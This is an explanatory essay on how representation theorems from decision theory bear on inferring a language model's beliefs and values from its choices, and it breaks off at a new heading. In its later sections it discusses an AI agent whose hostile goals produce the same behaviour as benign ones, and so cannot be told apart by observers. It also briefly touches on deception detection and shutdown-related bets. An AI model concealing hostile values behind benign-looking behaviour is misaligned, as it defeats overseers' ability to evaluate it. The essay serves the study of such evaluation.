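# Can an AI System's Beliefs and Values Be Identified from Its Choices? What Representation Theorems Show

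## How choices can measure beliefs and values

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, chooses between options when it is unsure of their outcomes. The standard model explains a choice by how likely the agent thinks various events are and how much it wants the possible results. Since the 1920s, philosophers, mathematicians and economists have also used the model in reverse, to work out from an agent's choices which beliefs and wants would produce them. Their main tool is a kind of mathematical result called a representation theorem, which can now be applied to AI. A researcher cannot simply look up what a large language model believes or wants, but can easily offer it thousands of choices and record the answers. How much the researcher can learn from those answers depends on what the theorems establish and on the assumptions behind them.

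### Why one choice is not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the standard example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. A *state* is a way the world may be that the walker can't control: it rains or it doesn't. An *act* is an option that yields an outcome in each state: taking the umbrella or leaving it. An *outcome* is a result the walker cares about: getting wet, staying dry but carrying an umbrella, or staying dry with free hands.

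A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A *utility* is a number that represents how strongly an agent values an outcome. A *preference* ranks one option above, below or equal to another, and an agent who ranks two options equally is *indifferent* between them. Some economists equate preference with choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, so an agent may have a preference that its choices never reveal.

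The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence in the state that brings it about. Suppose the walker has credence 0.6 in rain, and gives utility 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry with an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, since she will be dry with an umbrella whatever the weather. Leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

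Suppose a second walker has a credence of only 0.1 in rain. With the same utilities as the first, she would leave the umbrella at home, since leaving it would have an expected utility of 9. But she hates getting wet and gives it a utility of −100. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1, so she takes it too. An observer would see both walkers carrying umbrellas, though only the first expects rain. For any credence in rain above zero, a strong enough dislike of getting wet would lead to the same choice.

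In everyday life, observers infer beliefs from choices by assuming they already know the desires, or infer desires by assuming they know the beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. Animals' desires are easy to guess (food, safety, mates), so their behaviour reveals a good deal about their beliefs. A dog that creeps towards a sandwich when its owner leaves the room presumably thinks no one is looking. This method fails with language models because their goals are uncertain as well as their beliefs.

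### What the numbers mean

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utilities meant anything beyond an order of preference. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. But expected utility depends on more than the order. If the first walker's utilities change from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2, the order stays the same, but the better choice changes from taking the umbrella to leaving it. Leaving it now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore have to correspond to something about the agent.

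An agent's choices do not determine the size of its utility numbers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, compares utility to temperature. Since 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, it is a mistake to call the warmer temperature twice as hot, but differences in temperature that are equal on one scale are also equal on the other. Similarly, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each does not change the ranking of acts. In this sense, utility is *unique up to scale and zero point*.

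That leaves the problem of finding the gaps. Asking for a bare ranking of outcomes will not do it.

### Ramsey's method

In "Truth and Probability", an essay he drafted in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure an agent's beliefs and values from its choices. An experimenter offers the agent gambles, finds the points at which it is indifferent, and uses them to measure first its utilities and then its credences.

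Suppose an AI agent runs a research project and can receive one of four grants of computing time. Grant A gives 100 hours, B gives 40, D gives 15 and C gives none. The agent prefers A to B, B to D and D to C.

The observer begins by looking for an event that the agent thinks exactly as likely as not. She produces a coin and offers two gambles: "A if heads, C if tails" and "C if heads, A if tails". The agent is indifferent. Write p for its credence in heads and u for its utilities. If it ranks gambles by expected utility, then

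p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C) = p × u(C) + (1 − p) × u(A).

Since the agent prefers A to C, the two sides are equal only if p = 1/2. This number is the agent's own credence, whether or not the coin is fair.

Next the observer sets the scale by choosing u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. She then finds that the agent is indifferent between B for certain and the gamble "A if heads, C if tails". The gamble has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, so u(B) = 0.5. Forty hours are worth half as much to this agent as a hundred, so its utility is not proportional to hours. The agent is also indifferent between D and the gamble "B if heads, C if tails", so u(D) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.

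With the utilities in hand she can measure belief. Let E be the event that it rains in Boston tomorrow. The agent is indifferent between D for certain and the gamble "A if E, otherwise C". The gamble's expected utility is just the credence in E, because A counts 1 and C counts 0. D has utility 0.25, so the agent's credence in rain is 0.25. On any other scale the formula is

credence in E = (u(D) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

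The credence is a ratio of utility differences, so it does not depend on the scale or zero point the observer chooses. If she had set u(A) = 10 and u(C) = 1, she would have found u(D) = 3.25, and the credence would still be (3.25 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.25. The observed choices therefore determine a single credence, but they determine the utilities only up to scale and zero point.

The same method can assign utilities to outcomes beyond the first four. If the agent is indifferent between "200 hours if heads, C if tails" and "A if heads, B if tails", then 200 hours must have utility 1.5. The agent values going from 100 to 200 hours as much as going from nothing to 40.

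### What each step takes for granted

An observer who calculates an agent's beliefs and values from its choices already assumes that the agent ranks every pair of options, that its rankings are not circular, and that it chooses what it prefers. The agent must also understand what it is being offered. Someone who takes an apple over a banana because she thinks the banana is made of wax has not revealed that she prefers apples to bananas.

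The subject must also believe the offer is real, without changing its other beliefs as a result. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who persuades the subject that he has "the power of the Almighty". Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, repeats the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that anyone persuaded of this would have drastically changed their beliefs before the measuring began. The experimenter could instead ask the subject to choose *as if* the options were on offer, but this solution is doubtful for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to play a role. The observer may then measure the beliefs and values of that role instead of the model's own.

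Every step after the ranking depends on knowing when an agent is indifferent between two options. A single choice cannot show this, because an indifferent agent still has to pick one. Indifference is easier to detect in a language model than in a human subject, because an observer can read the model's choice probabilities from its logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities for its next word. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model indifferent between two options, and with no bias towards the one listed first, should give each label half of the choice probability. Swapping the order of the options is a natural check for that bias.

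The coin step needs an event that the agent does not care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral". Elliott argues that there may be no such events, and proves theorems in Ramsey's style that do not rely on them. The step also assumes that the agent's credences in heads and tails add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* makes explicit. An agent with credence 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails would show the same indifference, and the observer would record its credence in heads as one half.

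Fixing the scale assumes only that the agent prefers A to C. If it were indifferent between all outcomes, the procedure would stop there.

The steps for B and D assume that some outcome lies exactly halfway between two others, and that the agent weighs prizes only by its credences. Prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, drops the second assumption and lets attitudes to risk change the weights. Suppose this agent gives an even chance of a prize a weight of only 0.4. Then B is really worth 0.4 to it and D is worth 0.16, but it makes the same choices as described above, so the observer still records 0.5 and 0.25.

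In the last step, the observer assumes that the offer doesn't change the agent's credence in E, and that computing time is worth the same to the agent whether or not E happens. Rain in Boston probably doesn't affect what the computing time is worth. But if E were the cancellation of the project, the agent would win the hours only when they were worthless to it. It would then be reluctant to bet on E even if it thought E was likely, and the observer would mistake that reluctance for disbelief.

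The last step also requires an outcome that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble, but without one the observer loses only a little precision. For example, if the agent ranks "A if E, otherwise C" above D and below B, its credence in E lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Elliott (2024) makes the general point in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that weakening the most demanding assumptions often sacrifices only some precision. The assumptions about risk and the value of the prizes are more troublesome, because when they fail, the observer gets a precise but wrong answer.

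### Representation theorems

Ramsey's procedure works only if the agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. A representation theorem states these axioms and shows that, for any preferences that satisfy them, there are a credence function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The theorem also states how unique these functions are.

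Some axioms require consistency. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to D must also prefer A to D. Others require only that there are enough options to compare. In the modern version of Ramsey's theorem that Elliott presents, five of the eleven axioms are of this second kind, and an agent that violates them need not be irrational. Ramsey concludes that the credence function is unique and that the utility function is unique except for the choice of scale and zero point.

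John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem uses lotteries with known probabilities, so it measures only utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem recovers both credences and utilities from preferences over a vast range of acts. In the basic form of Jeffrey's theory, preferences do not fully determine even the credences.

These classical results concern an agent's preferences over every option in a rich domain, most of which no real agent will ever face. A test of an AI system yields only a finite list of answers, so in *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) turns to theorems made for finite data. One of them, due to the economist Sydney Afriat, concerns purchases at varying prices. Some utility function fits the purchases if and only if they pass a consistency test, which roughly requires that no purchase contradict the preferences revealed by the others. Anyone can run such a test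 on a language model without knowing the right answers. But passing shows only that some beliefs and values fit the choices, not which ones, because many different utility functions may fit the same finite list. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every test with dreadful beliefs and values.

### Acting as if, evidence, and having

People use these theorems to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the agent acts *as if* it had certain credences and utilities, and this is all the theorems prove about an agent that satisfies the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one.

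A stronger claim is that choices are *evidence* of credences and utilities that the agent really has and that help to cause what it does. Meacham and Weisberg challenge this with a story in which Sherlock Holmes takes a blow to the head and wakes with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but with his own preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, which are now both wrong. Elliott replies that no theorem could rule this out. Ramsey started from a psychological theory, that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want, and used choices to put numbers on its terms. Similarly, a physicist who calculates mass from momentum and velocity has already accepted that the three are related. This seems right, but it means that somebody still has to give reasons for thinking that anything like expected utility produces an AI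 system's choices, because the theorem cannot supply them.

The boldest claim is that *having* beliefs and desires consists in being representable in this way. Its best-known form is interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. A standard objection to reducing belief to preference, from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, features a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. Her preferences don't determine any credences, yet she may well think rain is likely. Elliott answers that her belief is a state that would typically guide her choices if she came to care about something. This reply keeps belief measurable, but it gives up the idea that belief is nothing more than her actual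 preferences.

Two incompatible assignments of beliefs and values might fit every choice an agent would make. If choices are only evidence of what the agent believes and values, at least one assignment is false, and the observer is missing a fact about the agent. But if having beliefs and values just means being representable as having them, there may be no further fact about which assignment is correct.

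Researchers and philosophers hold four views on whether an observer can identify an AI system's beliefs and values from its choices. The first is that choices suffice if the system's preferences are rich and orderly enough. The second is that choices narrow down a system's beliefs without singling them out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that this is so even for competent systems. The third is that the observer should also apply standards of reasonableness, and reject any interpretation that fits the choices only by attributing absurd beliefs or values to the system. The fourth is that the observer must also have evidence from inside the system, from its activations, mechanisms or training.

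## The view that choices are enough: Savage's theorem

The view that choices are enough rests mainly on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Savage starts with only a ranking of acts, whereas Ramsey needed an event that the agent thinks exactly as likely as not before he could measure anything else. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, exactly one credence function fits it, together with a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

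For Savage, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, such as "100 hours of computing time if it rains, 15 if it snows and none otherwise". The agent has to rank all such assignments. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, lists this assumption as a separate axiom because it matters so much to the theorem. The table gives Savage's seven official axioms, with examples about the AI agent that wants computing time for its research project.

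| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1, ordering | The agent ranks every pair of acts, perhaps as equal, and its rankings never run in a circle. | If it prefers 100 hours to 40 and 40 to 15, it prefers 100 to 15. |
| P2, sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcome whenever an event fails to occur, their ranking depends only on what they yield when it does occur. | Two bets both pay 15 hours if it stays dry. Raising this to 40 hours in both bets does not change which one the agent prefers. |
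| P3, state independence | The agent ranks outcomes in the same order given any event it considers possible. | It prefers 100 hours to 40 if it rains, and also if it stays dry. |
| P4, probability principle | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | If it would rather bet on rain than on snow for 100 hours, it would also rather do so for 40. |
| P5, non-triviality | The agent prefers at least one act to another. | It prefers 100 hours to none. |
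| P6, fine division | If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing either act's outcome there leaves the preference intact. | It prefers 100 hours to 40, and still does if it would lose the 100 hours should a coin land heads 30 times running. |
| P7, dominance | If the agent prefers an act to every outcome that another act could yield, it does not prefer the other act. The same holds in reverse. | If it prefers a certain 100 hours to each prize in a lottery, it does not prefer the lottery, even one with infinitely many prizes. |

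Of these axioms, Bradley thinks that only P2 and P1's ban on cyclic preferences are clear candidates for principles of rational preference. P4 connects preference with belief, and would persuade only someone who already accepts Savage's view of how beliefs guide bets. P5, P6 and the requirement that the agent rank every pair of acts are included for mathematical reasons.

### From bets to beliefs and values

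Savage finds the credences first and then the utilities, the reverse of Ramsey's order. Suppose an observer offers the agent a choice between "100 hours if it rains, otherwise none" and "100 hours if it snows, otherwise none". The prizes are the same, so if the agent prefers the bet on rain, the natural explanation is that it thinks rain is more likely. P4 guarantees that the agent would still prefer the bet on rain with a different pair of prizes. The observer can rank events from least to most likely, by the agent's lights, by comparing its choices between bets on many pairs of events.

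P2 makes this ranking behave like a ranking of probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks rain is more likely than snow, and fog never occurs with either. Neither bet pays anything in fog. If the observer changes both bets to also pay 100 hours in fog, P2 ensures that the agent's preference stays the same, so the agent must think "rain or fog" is more likely than "snow or fog".

A ranking of events does not yet determine their numerical probabilities. With finitely many states, several probability functions usually fit the same ranking. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2018) recall an example with only five states in which a ranking meets all the conditions above but no probability function fits it.

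P6 closes this gap by letting the observer divide the world into as many almost equally likely parts as she needs to measure the agent's credences. Ten tosses of a coin that the agent considers fair can turn out in 1,024 ways. Suppose the agent would rather bet on rain than on any 255 of these sequences, but would rather bet on any 257 of them than on rain. Its credence in rain then lies between 255/1,024 and 257/1,024, or roughly 0.249 and 0.251. Twenty tosses narrow the range to about two millionths, and as the number of tosses grows, the ranges close in on a single number. Savage derives the almost equal parts from P6 and the other axioms, so he doesn't need to assume that a fair coin exists. His proof needs at least as many events as there are real numbers, but Gaifman and Liu show that a countable infinity, as many as there are whole numbers, is enough.

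Once the observer knows the credences, she can treat any act with finitely many outcomes as a lottery with known probabilities. She can then use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive the utilities, much as Ramsey's method derives them from coin gambles. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

The credences are unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state, and Bradley points out that the axioms do not establish this. The method also covers only events that the agent's acts do not influence, and it gives no credence for what the agent will do. A safety researcher might well want to know whether an AI agent expects to follow an instruction.

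### Why a representation might count as belief

Ramsey and Savage distrusted introspection as a measure of belief. Ramsey observed that people often feel practically nothing about the beliefs they hold most firmly, because nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. Both men therefore understood the strength of a belief in terms of how a person would act. Savage explained preference in the same way. On his account, preferring one act to another means that you would choose it if those were the only two options.

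Later philosophers tied beliefs and values more closely to choices. Patrick Maher treats assigning credences and utilities to an agent as a way of interpreting its preferences. Cozic and Hill (2015), in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts*, examine and are sympathetic to the idea that the theorems define the concepts of decision theory. Under such a definition, anyone can check whether an agent has credence 0.25 in rain, because that depends only on which bets the agent would take.

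The view also assumes very little about the agent. Bradley notes that anything whose choices follow a pattern can have preferences in this sense, whatever its psychology, and that researchers have usefully applied decision theory to animals, plants, machines and groups. This is probably the view's greatest attraction for AI, because an observer could measure a language model's beliefs without first settling whether it thinks or feels as a person does.

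In *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Elliott (2015) defends the weaker claim that credences and utilities are largely explained by their connection with preferences. He finds serious drawbacks in Savage's theorem, and argues that no existing theorem explains belief and desire in wholly non-mental terms. If a preference is itself a judgement, an observer who infers beliefs and desires from preferences has already assumed one kind of mental state.

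### AI systems as experimental subjects

Applying Savage's theorem requires far more answers than a person could give. People also get tired, remember what they said earlier and try to appear consistent. A researcher can ask a language model each question in a fresh context, so that no earlier answer affects the next. If the model reasons at length before it answers, she cannot read its choice probabilities directly, but she can estimate them by asking the question many times and counting the answers. Andrews suggests that the large number of possible choice problems, which limits experiments on people, may be an advantage with language models, because researchers can easily generate both problems and answers.

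Relying on choices alone is difficult, Bradley argues, because an observer can see which act the agent picks but not which outcomes the agent expects from each act. The natural remedy is to describe the acts in words, but Bradley asks why the researcher shouldn't then simply ask the subject what it prefers. Experiments on language models already use words, so the researcher loses little by relying on them, though she has to assume that the model understands each description as she does.

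Even a tireless subject cannot compare every pair of acts. Ten states and five outcomes allow nearly 9.8 million acts, which form about 48 trillion pairs, and P6 requires infinitely many events. A practical test therefore needs a theorem about finite lists of choices.

### Testing a finite list of choices

Afriat's theorem is the model for such tests. Suppose the AI agent has 20 credits to spend on computing hours and units of storage. When an hour costs 2 credits and a unit of storage costs 1, it buys a basket of 8 hours and 4 units. When an hour costs 1 credit and a unit of storage costs 2, it buys a basket of 4 hours and 8 units. Each time, the agent spent all 20 credits, although the other basket would have cost only 16. No utility function that always rises with more of both goods can explain both choices.

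Afriat's condition rules out such contradictions, including those that involve a long chain of purchases. Economists also measure how badly an agent violates the condition. They ignore alternatives that would have cost nearly as much as the chosen basket, and see how many they must ignore before the contradiction disappears. Here it disappears once they ignore every alternative that costs at least 80% of the budget, so the agent scores 0.8 out of 1. Andrews cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, though the problems were simple and involved two goods.

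Afriat's theorem concerns values only. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives the corresponding condition for beliefs and values together. In its setting, an agent spends a budget on claims that pay out in particular states. A rain claim pays one credit if it rains on a given day, and a dry claim pays one credit if it does not. The observer changes the prices from round to round and records the purchases.

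An example from Echenique and Saito's *Supplement to "Savage in the Market"* (2015) shows what the condition can detect. The weather is added here for illustration:

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the agent could not have afforded its round 2 purchase in round 1. But no single credence in rain explains both. Echenique and Saito assume that the agent is not risk-loving, so that each further credit adds no more utility than the one before. Write u′(2) for the marginal utility at two credits, meaning the rate at which utility rises there. An agent that maximises expected utility spreads its budget so that, in each state,

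credence in the state × marginal utility there = λ × price of the claim,

where λ is the same for both states within a round. Dividing the equation for rain by the equation for dry weather removes λ. In round 1 this gives

(credence in rain / credence in dry) × u′(2)/u′(1) = 3/2.

Since u′(2) is no greater than u′(1), the agent must think rain at least 1.5 times as likely as dry weather, so its credence in rain is at least 0.6. In round 2 the prices are equal and the agent buys more dry claims, so by the same reasoning its credence in rain is at most 0.5. No single credence fits both rounds unless a credit is worth different amounts in rain and in dry weather.

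The general condition is called the *Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility*, or SARSEU. The observer lists pairs of payoffs, with the larger on the left. Each state and each round must appear as often on the left as on the right, so that the unknown credences and the λs cancel out. For each pair, she divides the price of the claim on the left by the price of the claim on the right, then multiplies the results together. SARSEU requires the product to be at most 1 for every such list. In the example, the pairs are 2 credits in rain against 1 in dry weather, from round 1, and 4 credits in dry weather against 3 in rain, from round 2. The product is 3/2 × 1/1 = 1.5, so the agent violates SARSEU. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes the condition as a form of downward-sloping demand, the rule that people buy less of what costs more.

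Echenique and Saito prove that purchases satisfy SARSEU if and only if some credence function and some utility function of the assumed shape explain them all. Nobody could check every balanced list of pairs by hand, because the lists can be of any length. The observer can instead take logarithms, which turn the products in the equations into sums and give her a system of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the logarithms of the credences, the marginal utilities and the λs. For 100 rounds and five states, there are 605 unknowns and 500 equations. Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, quickly determines whether a solution exists.

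### Andrews's proposal for language models

Andrews proposes to run this test on language models. The researcher gives the model a fixed role, describes the states, and asks it to divide a budget among claims at many prices. The researcher also words the same problem in several ways and counts any inconsistency between the versions against the model. To measure the size of a failure, Andrews ignores comparisons between nearly equal payoffs. The agent in the example fails only because the observer counts 4 credits as more than 3. If the observer ignores differences that small, the agent's purchases pass, with a penalty of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

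A developer could also use the penalty in training to make a model's choices more consistent without specifying what it should believe or value. When Andrews revised the proposal in August 2026, no one appeared to have tried SARSEU or any similar test on a language model. People do not do especially well on SARSEU. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) found that most people's choices fit some utility function, but not expected utility with a single set of credences.

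Andrews warns that passing the test would not show which credences and utilities the model has. If a rain claim in the example cost 4 instead of 1 in round 2, the same purchases would pass, and every credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.8 would fit them. With a credence of 0.6, the agent's marginal utility is the same at one credit as at two, but drops by more than half between three and four. With a credence of 0.8, the drop comes between one and two credits, and there is none between three and four.

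A defender of choices can reply that the observer should ask more questions. She could vary the prices until the agent buys equal numbers of rain and dry claims. Its marginal utility is then the same in both states, so the ratio of the prices equals the ratio of the credences. If this happens when rain claims cost 7 and dry claims cost 3, the credence in rain is 0.7. (If the agent's marginal utility jumps at that payoff, it will buy equal numbers at a range of prices, and the observer will learn only a range of credences.) This is a strong reply, and language models make it practical. But it still assumes that the agent has a single credence in rain and that a credit is worth the same to it whether or not it rains.

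Asking more questions also helps to check the first of those assumptions. Some cautious agents have a set of credences instead of a single one, and judge each purchase by the least favourable credence in the set. Echenique and Saito prove that with two states and two rounds, such an agent's purchases always fit a single credence as well. They also give an example with four rounds in which the purchases fit a set of credences but no single one.

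Failing the test can also be misleading. In another of their examples, an agent has credence 1/3 in one state and maximises expected utility perfectly, but the test still classifies it as inconsistent because it values the tenth credit twice as much as any other.

### Acts that could not exist

The main technical objection to Savage is that he requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states. These include *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state. Savage uses constant acts to rank outcomes, but many outcomes cannot occur in every state. Gaifman and Liu discuss Savage's own example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. The constant act for the outcome of a good six-egg omelette would produce that omelette even if the sixth egg were rotten. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions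 another strange act that the agent must rank, in which a coin flip determines whether there is a nuclear attack.

The economist Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage answered that such acts are like construction lines in geometry, and that the agent need not be able to perform them as long as it can say whether they would be attractive. This is a fair answer for acts that are merely unavailable. For example, an AI agent can compare two grants of computing time even if neither is available.

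It works less well for acts that make no sense. Bradley considers a life insurance policy. Money paid after the policyholder's death does not have the same value to her as money paid during her life, so a full description of the outcome is "paid and dead". The constant act with this outcome would make her paid and dead even in states where she is alive. It is hard to see what a preference about such an act would be. A language model would probably answer if a researcher asked, but the answer might reflect how the model handles contradictory instructions rather than its credences.

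Another way to avoid impossible acts is to describe outcomes more coarsely. A traveller cannot arrive by plane if the airline has cancelled the flight, but she may be able to arrive by noon either way. Money is coarser still, and Echenique and Saito's test uses only money, so it needs no impossible acts. But coarse outcomes tend to change in value from state to state. Bradley's example is £100, which is worth less when inflation is high. Changing the outcome to "£100 while inflation is low" fixes its value, but then the agent has to consider receiving it while inflation is high. Savage suggested that outcomes are ultimately experiences, which might seem to have the same value in every state. Bradley replies that he generally prefers amusement to sadness, but not when a close friend has died.

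Gaifman and Liu weaken the requirement by showing that Savage's method needs only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. Bets with these two prizes are enough to measure all the agent's credences. The observer can then find the utility of any other outcome using only states in which that outcome can occur.

Suppose the constant prizes are 100 hours, with utility 1, and no hours, with utility 0. The agent has credence 0.8 that a supplier will deliver a new chip, and the observer wants to know how much the agent values running its experiment on that chip. She offers it a choice between the act "run the experiment on the new chip if it arrives, otherwise receive no hours" and bets that give 100 hours in only some of the cases in which the chip arrives. The agent is indifferent when those cases have a total credence of 0.6, so the observer can infer that the experiment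 has utility 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 without asking the agent to imagine using a chip that never arrived.

However, the result covers only acts with finitely many outcomes. Gaifman and Liu think this limitation is acceptable because real decisions involve a finite number of options and outcomes. It doesn't matter for tests of AI systems, which are always finite. The result still requires that the agent be able to receive both prizes in every state, and that each prize have the same value to the agent in all of them. It is hard to think of a prize that would meet this requirement when the bets are about whether the operators will shut the agent down.

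## The view that choices leave beliefs and values open

David Lewis argued in 1983 that behaviour cannot settle what someone believes and wants, even if that person maximises expected utility perfectly. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, including how Karl would behave after any course of experience. Lewis thought the interpreter would still find many incompatible sets of beliefs and desires that fit Karl equally well. Savage's theorem seems to imply the opposite, but Elliott (2021) reconstructs Lewis's argument in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* and concludes that it doesn't conflict with the theorem, because Lewis and Savage start from different facts about choice.

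### Three worlds that no behaviour tells apart

Suppose an AI agent is writing a medical report, and its operators will switch it off for good when it stops. It can finish the report or stop early. If it finishes, nobody may ever open the report, researchers may read it and make no use of it, or it may lead to a new drug. The agent will never find out which. Elliott's example uses three unnamed *worlds*, where a world is a complete way for everything to go. His numbers fit this case:

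| What happens after the agent finishes | Credence (benevolent interpretation) | Utility (benevolent interpretation) | Credence (hostile interpretation) | Utility (hostile interpretation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the report | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Researchers read it but make no use of it | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| It leads to a new drug | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On the benevolent interpretation, the agent thinks a new drug is the likeliest of the three results and wants it most. On the hostile interpretation, it is certain that no drug will come of the report, and it would rather nobody opened the report than that it led to one. Yet the total credence is 0.6 on both, and so is the average utility, weighted by credence:

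(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 7.

Following Jeffrey, Lewis lets an agent have credences about its own acts, and he values an act by the average utility of the worlds in which the agent performs it. Finishing the report therefore has utility 7 on both interpretations. If stopping early has utility 5 on both, the agent finishes either way.

New evidence does not separate the interpretations, because the agent sees and does the same things in all three worlds. Any evidence it receives therefore rules out all three or none. Suppose it reads a message that rules out some of the other worlds, whose credences total 0.2. It then divides its remaining credences by 0.8 so that they again add to 1. The benevolent credences become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, and the hostile ones become 0.375, 0.375 and 0. Both sets now total 0.75, and the average utility is still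 7.

If an observer gives the agent a button that is supposed to make the drug more likely, and the agent presses it, the agent may want the drug or something else that it expects the button to bring about. Pressing the button is just more behaviour, and the worlds in which the agent presses it form a new group whose credences and utilities an interpreter can adjust in the same way.

Elliott considers whether an interpreter could do better by identifying the agent's credences and utilities separately, from different parts of its physical state. The interpreter could then work out what the agent would do with one interpretation's credences and the other's utilities. With the hostile credences and the benevolent utilities, finishing the report has an average utility of only 4.5, so the agent would stop early. This distinguishes the two interpretations in the table, but it doesn't rule out other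 rivals. One of them swaps the first and last worlds, with credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 9, 6 and 3. For any set of utilities, the agent would act the same way with the benevolent credences and those utilities as with the swapped credences and the same utilities swapped.

The argument also assumes that the agent's basic values never change. If being confident of a friendship made someone care more and more about the friend, interpreting her as confident would eventually predict different behaviour from interpreting her as not confident. Elliott doubts that values usually change in such an orderly way. He also notes that the argument does not depend on Jeffrey's theory, since philosophers have constructed versions of the argument for several other theories, including ones like Savage's.

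Both interpretations of the medical agent predict the same behaviour after any evidence, so an observer who only wants to predict its behaviour doesn't need to know which is correct. The difference matters to an observer who wants to know whether the agent cares about patients, because watching it work doesn't reveal this.

### Changed options and changed evidence

An observer who wants to derive an agent's preference ranking from its choices has to know what the agent would choose given different options, but Lewis's interpreter knows only how the agent would behave given different evidence. Elliott argues that this knowledge does not reveal the whole ranking, so the interpreter cannot apply Savage's theorem.

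Suppose the AI agent can run an experiment on any of four computers, prefers them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and uses computer 1. To discover how it ranks 3 and 4, the interpreter would have to know what it would do after learning only that it will use 3 or 4. But real evidence always includes more than that. For example, a message that computers 1 and 2 have overheated might lead the agent to expect 3 to overheat too, because it is in the same room, and so to choose 4. An interpreter who assumed that the message had not changed the agent's ranking of 3 and 4 would wrongly conclude that it had preferred 4 to 3 before the message.

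Giving the agent more options does not solve the problem. If it could make anything come true, it would always bring about the world it most prefers, or the best one its evidence left open. Its choices would show how it ranks single worlds but not how it ranks gambles, and Ramsey and Savage both need gambles to measure credence.

Elliott thinks other philosophers miss the main point when they suggest that Lewis could ignore Savage's theorem because it requires preferences about impossible acts. For an agent that cares about only two or three outcomes, all the acts Savage requires may be possible, and Lewis's argument still applies to that agent.

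Elliott argues that choices under changed options, which economists use, need not reveal the agent's original preferences either. Suppose someone has a hundred options, numbered from best to worst, and takes option 1. If she had only options 83 and 84, she would supposedly take 83. But something about her would have to be different, since she would otherwise still try to take option 1, and the only plausible difference is in what she believes she can do.

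A person deciding between a Thai and an Italian restaurant may suppose that she will go to one of them, but she could also stay at home or sing in the street. Believing that only two options exist is much stronger than supposing that she will take one of those two. A world in which she could do nothing else would be very strange, and if she found herself in it, she would probably revise many of her other beliefs. Her choice would then depend on those new beliefs.

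Elliott accepts that removing a few options may leave the agent's other beliefs almost unchanged. His argument is therefore strongest against the claim that choices could determine *all* of an agent's beliefs and values, which would require its preferences over an enormous range of options. It gives much less reason to doubt that an experimenter could measure one credence with a few ordinary bets.

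### When the offer is itself evidence

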